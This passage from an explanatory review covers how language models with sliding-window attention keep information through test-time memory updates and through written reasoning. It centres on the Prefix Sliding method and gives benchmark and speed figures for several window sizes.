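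Later designs have narrowed the gap for some kinds of recall. *Titan-Llama* (2026) adds a neural memory to a pretrained model whose attention covers only one segment of the text at a time. The model matched full attention at finding a passkey, even in 32,000 tokens, but was worse at every length when it had to return several values. *Modular TTT* (2026) tested several memories that update as the model reads, in models with up to 1.45 billion parameters, and concluded that they are "not yet reliable exact-recall mechanisms". *Memory Caching* (2026) saves copies of a recurrent model's state as it reads, so the memory grows with the text instead of staying a fixed size. This improved recall, although transformers remained the most accurate.

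*Anchor* (William, Li and colleagues, 2026) converted Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to sliding windows with a memory that trains on the text. In Llama, only the memories in the first two and last four of 32 layers seemed to matter. Switching off the updates in these six layers raised perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 10 to 488, while switching them off in the other 26 made almost no difference. Models with short windows and no memory do far better than 488, so switching off the updates must have disrupted the model's computation in some way besides depriving it of earlier text.

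The converted models recalled 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as those made with LoLCATs, an earlier conversion method, and needed only a tenth of the memory for their state. But LoLCATs is a weak baseline. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* compared it with a plain 128-token window plus the first four tokens, which requires no training. In 4,000-token needle tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the plain window succeeded 9 to 17 percent of the time and LoLCATs 0 to 4 percent, so a poorly trained memory can evidently be worse than none. The plain window's success rate was also higher than the roughly 3 percent of the text it covers, so in this case a little information does seem to have passed from layer to layer.

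Weight updates may work better as a supplement to full attention than as a substitute for it. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) added them to four models that kept full attention, and scores on the RULER tests rose by 2.9 to 4.1 points.

### Written reasoning as memory

A model can also carry information forward by writing it down, if the window is long enough to hold the notes it still needs. Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.8 percent on the GSM8K mathematics problems with full attention. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* reports that it scored 2.7 percent with a 64-token window and 49.2 percent with a 512-token one. The question probably falls outside a 64-token window before the model finishes its answer.

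*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the prompt, including the question, in memory along with the most recent few thousand tokens. It deletes the reasoning in between. With a 100-token prompt and a window of 4,096 tokens, the model never has more than 4,196 tokens in memory, however long it reasons.

They applied this to Qwen3-1.7B without further training. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions. The scores are averages over 64 runs, and the speeds were measured while one chip generated many answers at once.

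| Window | AIME 2025 score | Average length of AIME answers, tokens | GPQA score | Tokens per second at 32,000 tokens | Tokens per second at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 27.7% | 47,643 | 35.9% | 8,973 | 8,737 |
| 4,096 | 33.9% | 29,943 | 37.0% | 5,479 | 5,224 |
| 8,192 | 35.8% | 19,373 | 38.0% | 3,291 | 2,788 |
| 16,384 | 35.3% | 19,872 | 38.2% | 2,441 | 1,420 |
| Full attention | 34.2% | 19,158 | 37.6% | 1,477 | 448 |

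With a window of 8,192 tokens, the model did as well as with full attention and wrote answers of about the same length, although the window held less than half of an average answer. The lead of 1.6 points on AIME could easily be due to chance, since the competition has only 30 problems.

A 4,096-token window gave nearly the same score, but the answers were 56 percent longer. With a 2,048-token window, they were two and a half times as long, and the score fell. The model may have been repeating steps that had dropped out of the window, or a few attempts may have looped until they reached the length limit. Longer answers offset part of the speed gain. At 32,000 tokens, the model generates text 3.7 times as fast with the 4,096-token window as with full attention, so an AIME answer, though longer, would take a bit less than half the time. Muennighoff and colleagues put the overall speed-up at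 about three times.

Their explanation is that most intermediate reasoning soon stops mattering. To work out ((42 + 84) × 4) − 5, a model first adds 42 and 84. Once it has written 126, it no longer needs the steps of the addition, and once it has multiplied to get 504, it no longer needs the 126. Each result it writes is a new token at the end of the text, so the model can keep a fact available indefinitely by restating it before it leaves the window. Copying a number into the text this way doesn't weaken it, whereas a signal passed from layer to layer weakens at each step.

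A check they made for training purposes supports this explanation. They took long answers written with a 2,048-token window and recalculated the probabilities of the last 2,048 tokens from a shortened text. Keeping the last 4,096 tokens of the answer gave each of those tokens its full window again, and the probabilities came close to the original ones. Keeping 8,192 brought them only slightly closer, and 16,384 made hardly any further difference. Very little information from text beyond the window was therefore reaching the model through its layers. The earlier reasoning it still used must have been mostly in the prompt or restated nearby.

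Keeping the prompt in context is essential. With a plain sliding window, longer reasoning soon stopped improving performance because the model no longer had access to the problem. Restarting the model with a summary of its reasoning, or with only the last 256 tokens, could reach good scores but took more time, partly because the model had to process the same text again. In one example, the model started the problem over despite having a summary of its earlier work.

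Prefix Sliding needs a much longer window for programming, with 16,384 tokens required to match full attention on LiveCodeBench. The model would begin a function, reason in the comments for thousands of tokens, and then continue the code after the beginning had left the window. A half-written function can't be replaced by a short result the way a sum can. Muennighoff and colleagues expect that training with the window would teach the model to comment less, but they haven't tested this on code.

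Reading is harder than reasoning in this respect, because the model doesn't write the text and may be unable to predict which details it will need. A document in the prompt stays in memory in full, so Prefix Sliding saves no memory on it. If the model opens a file longer than the window while working, the beginning will drop out of the window before the model reaches the end.
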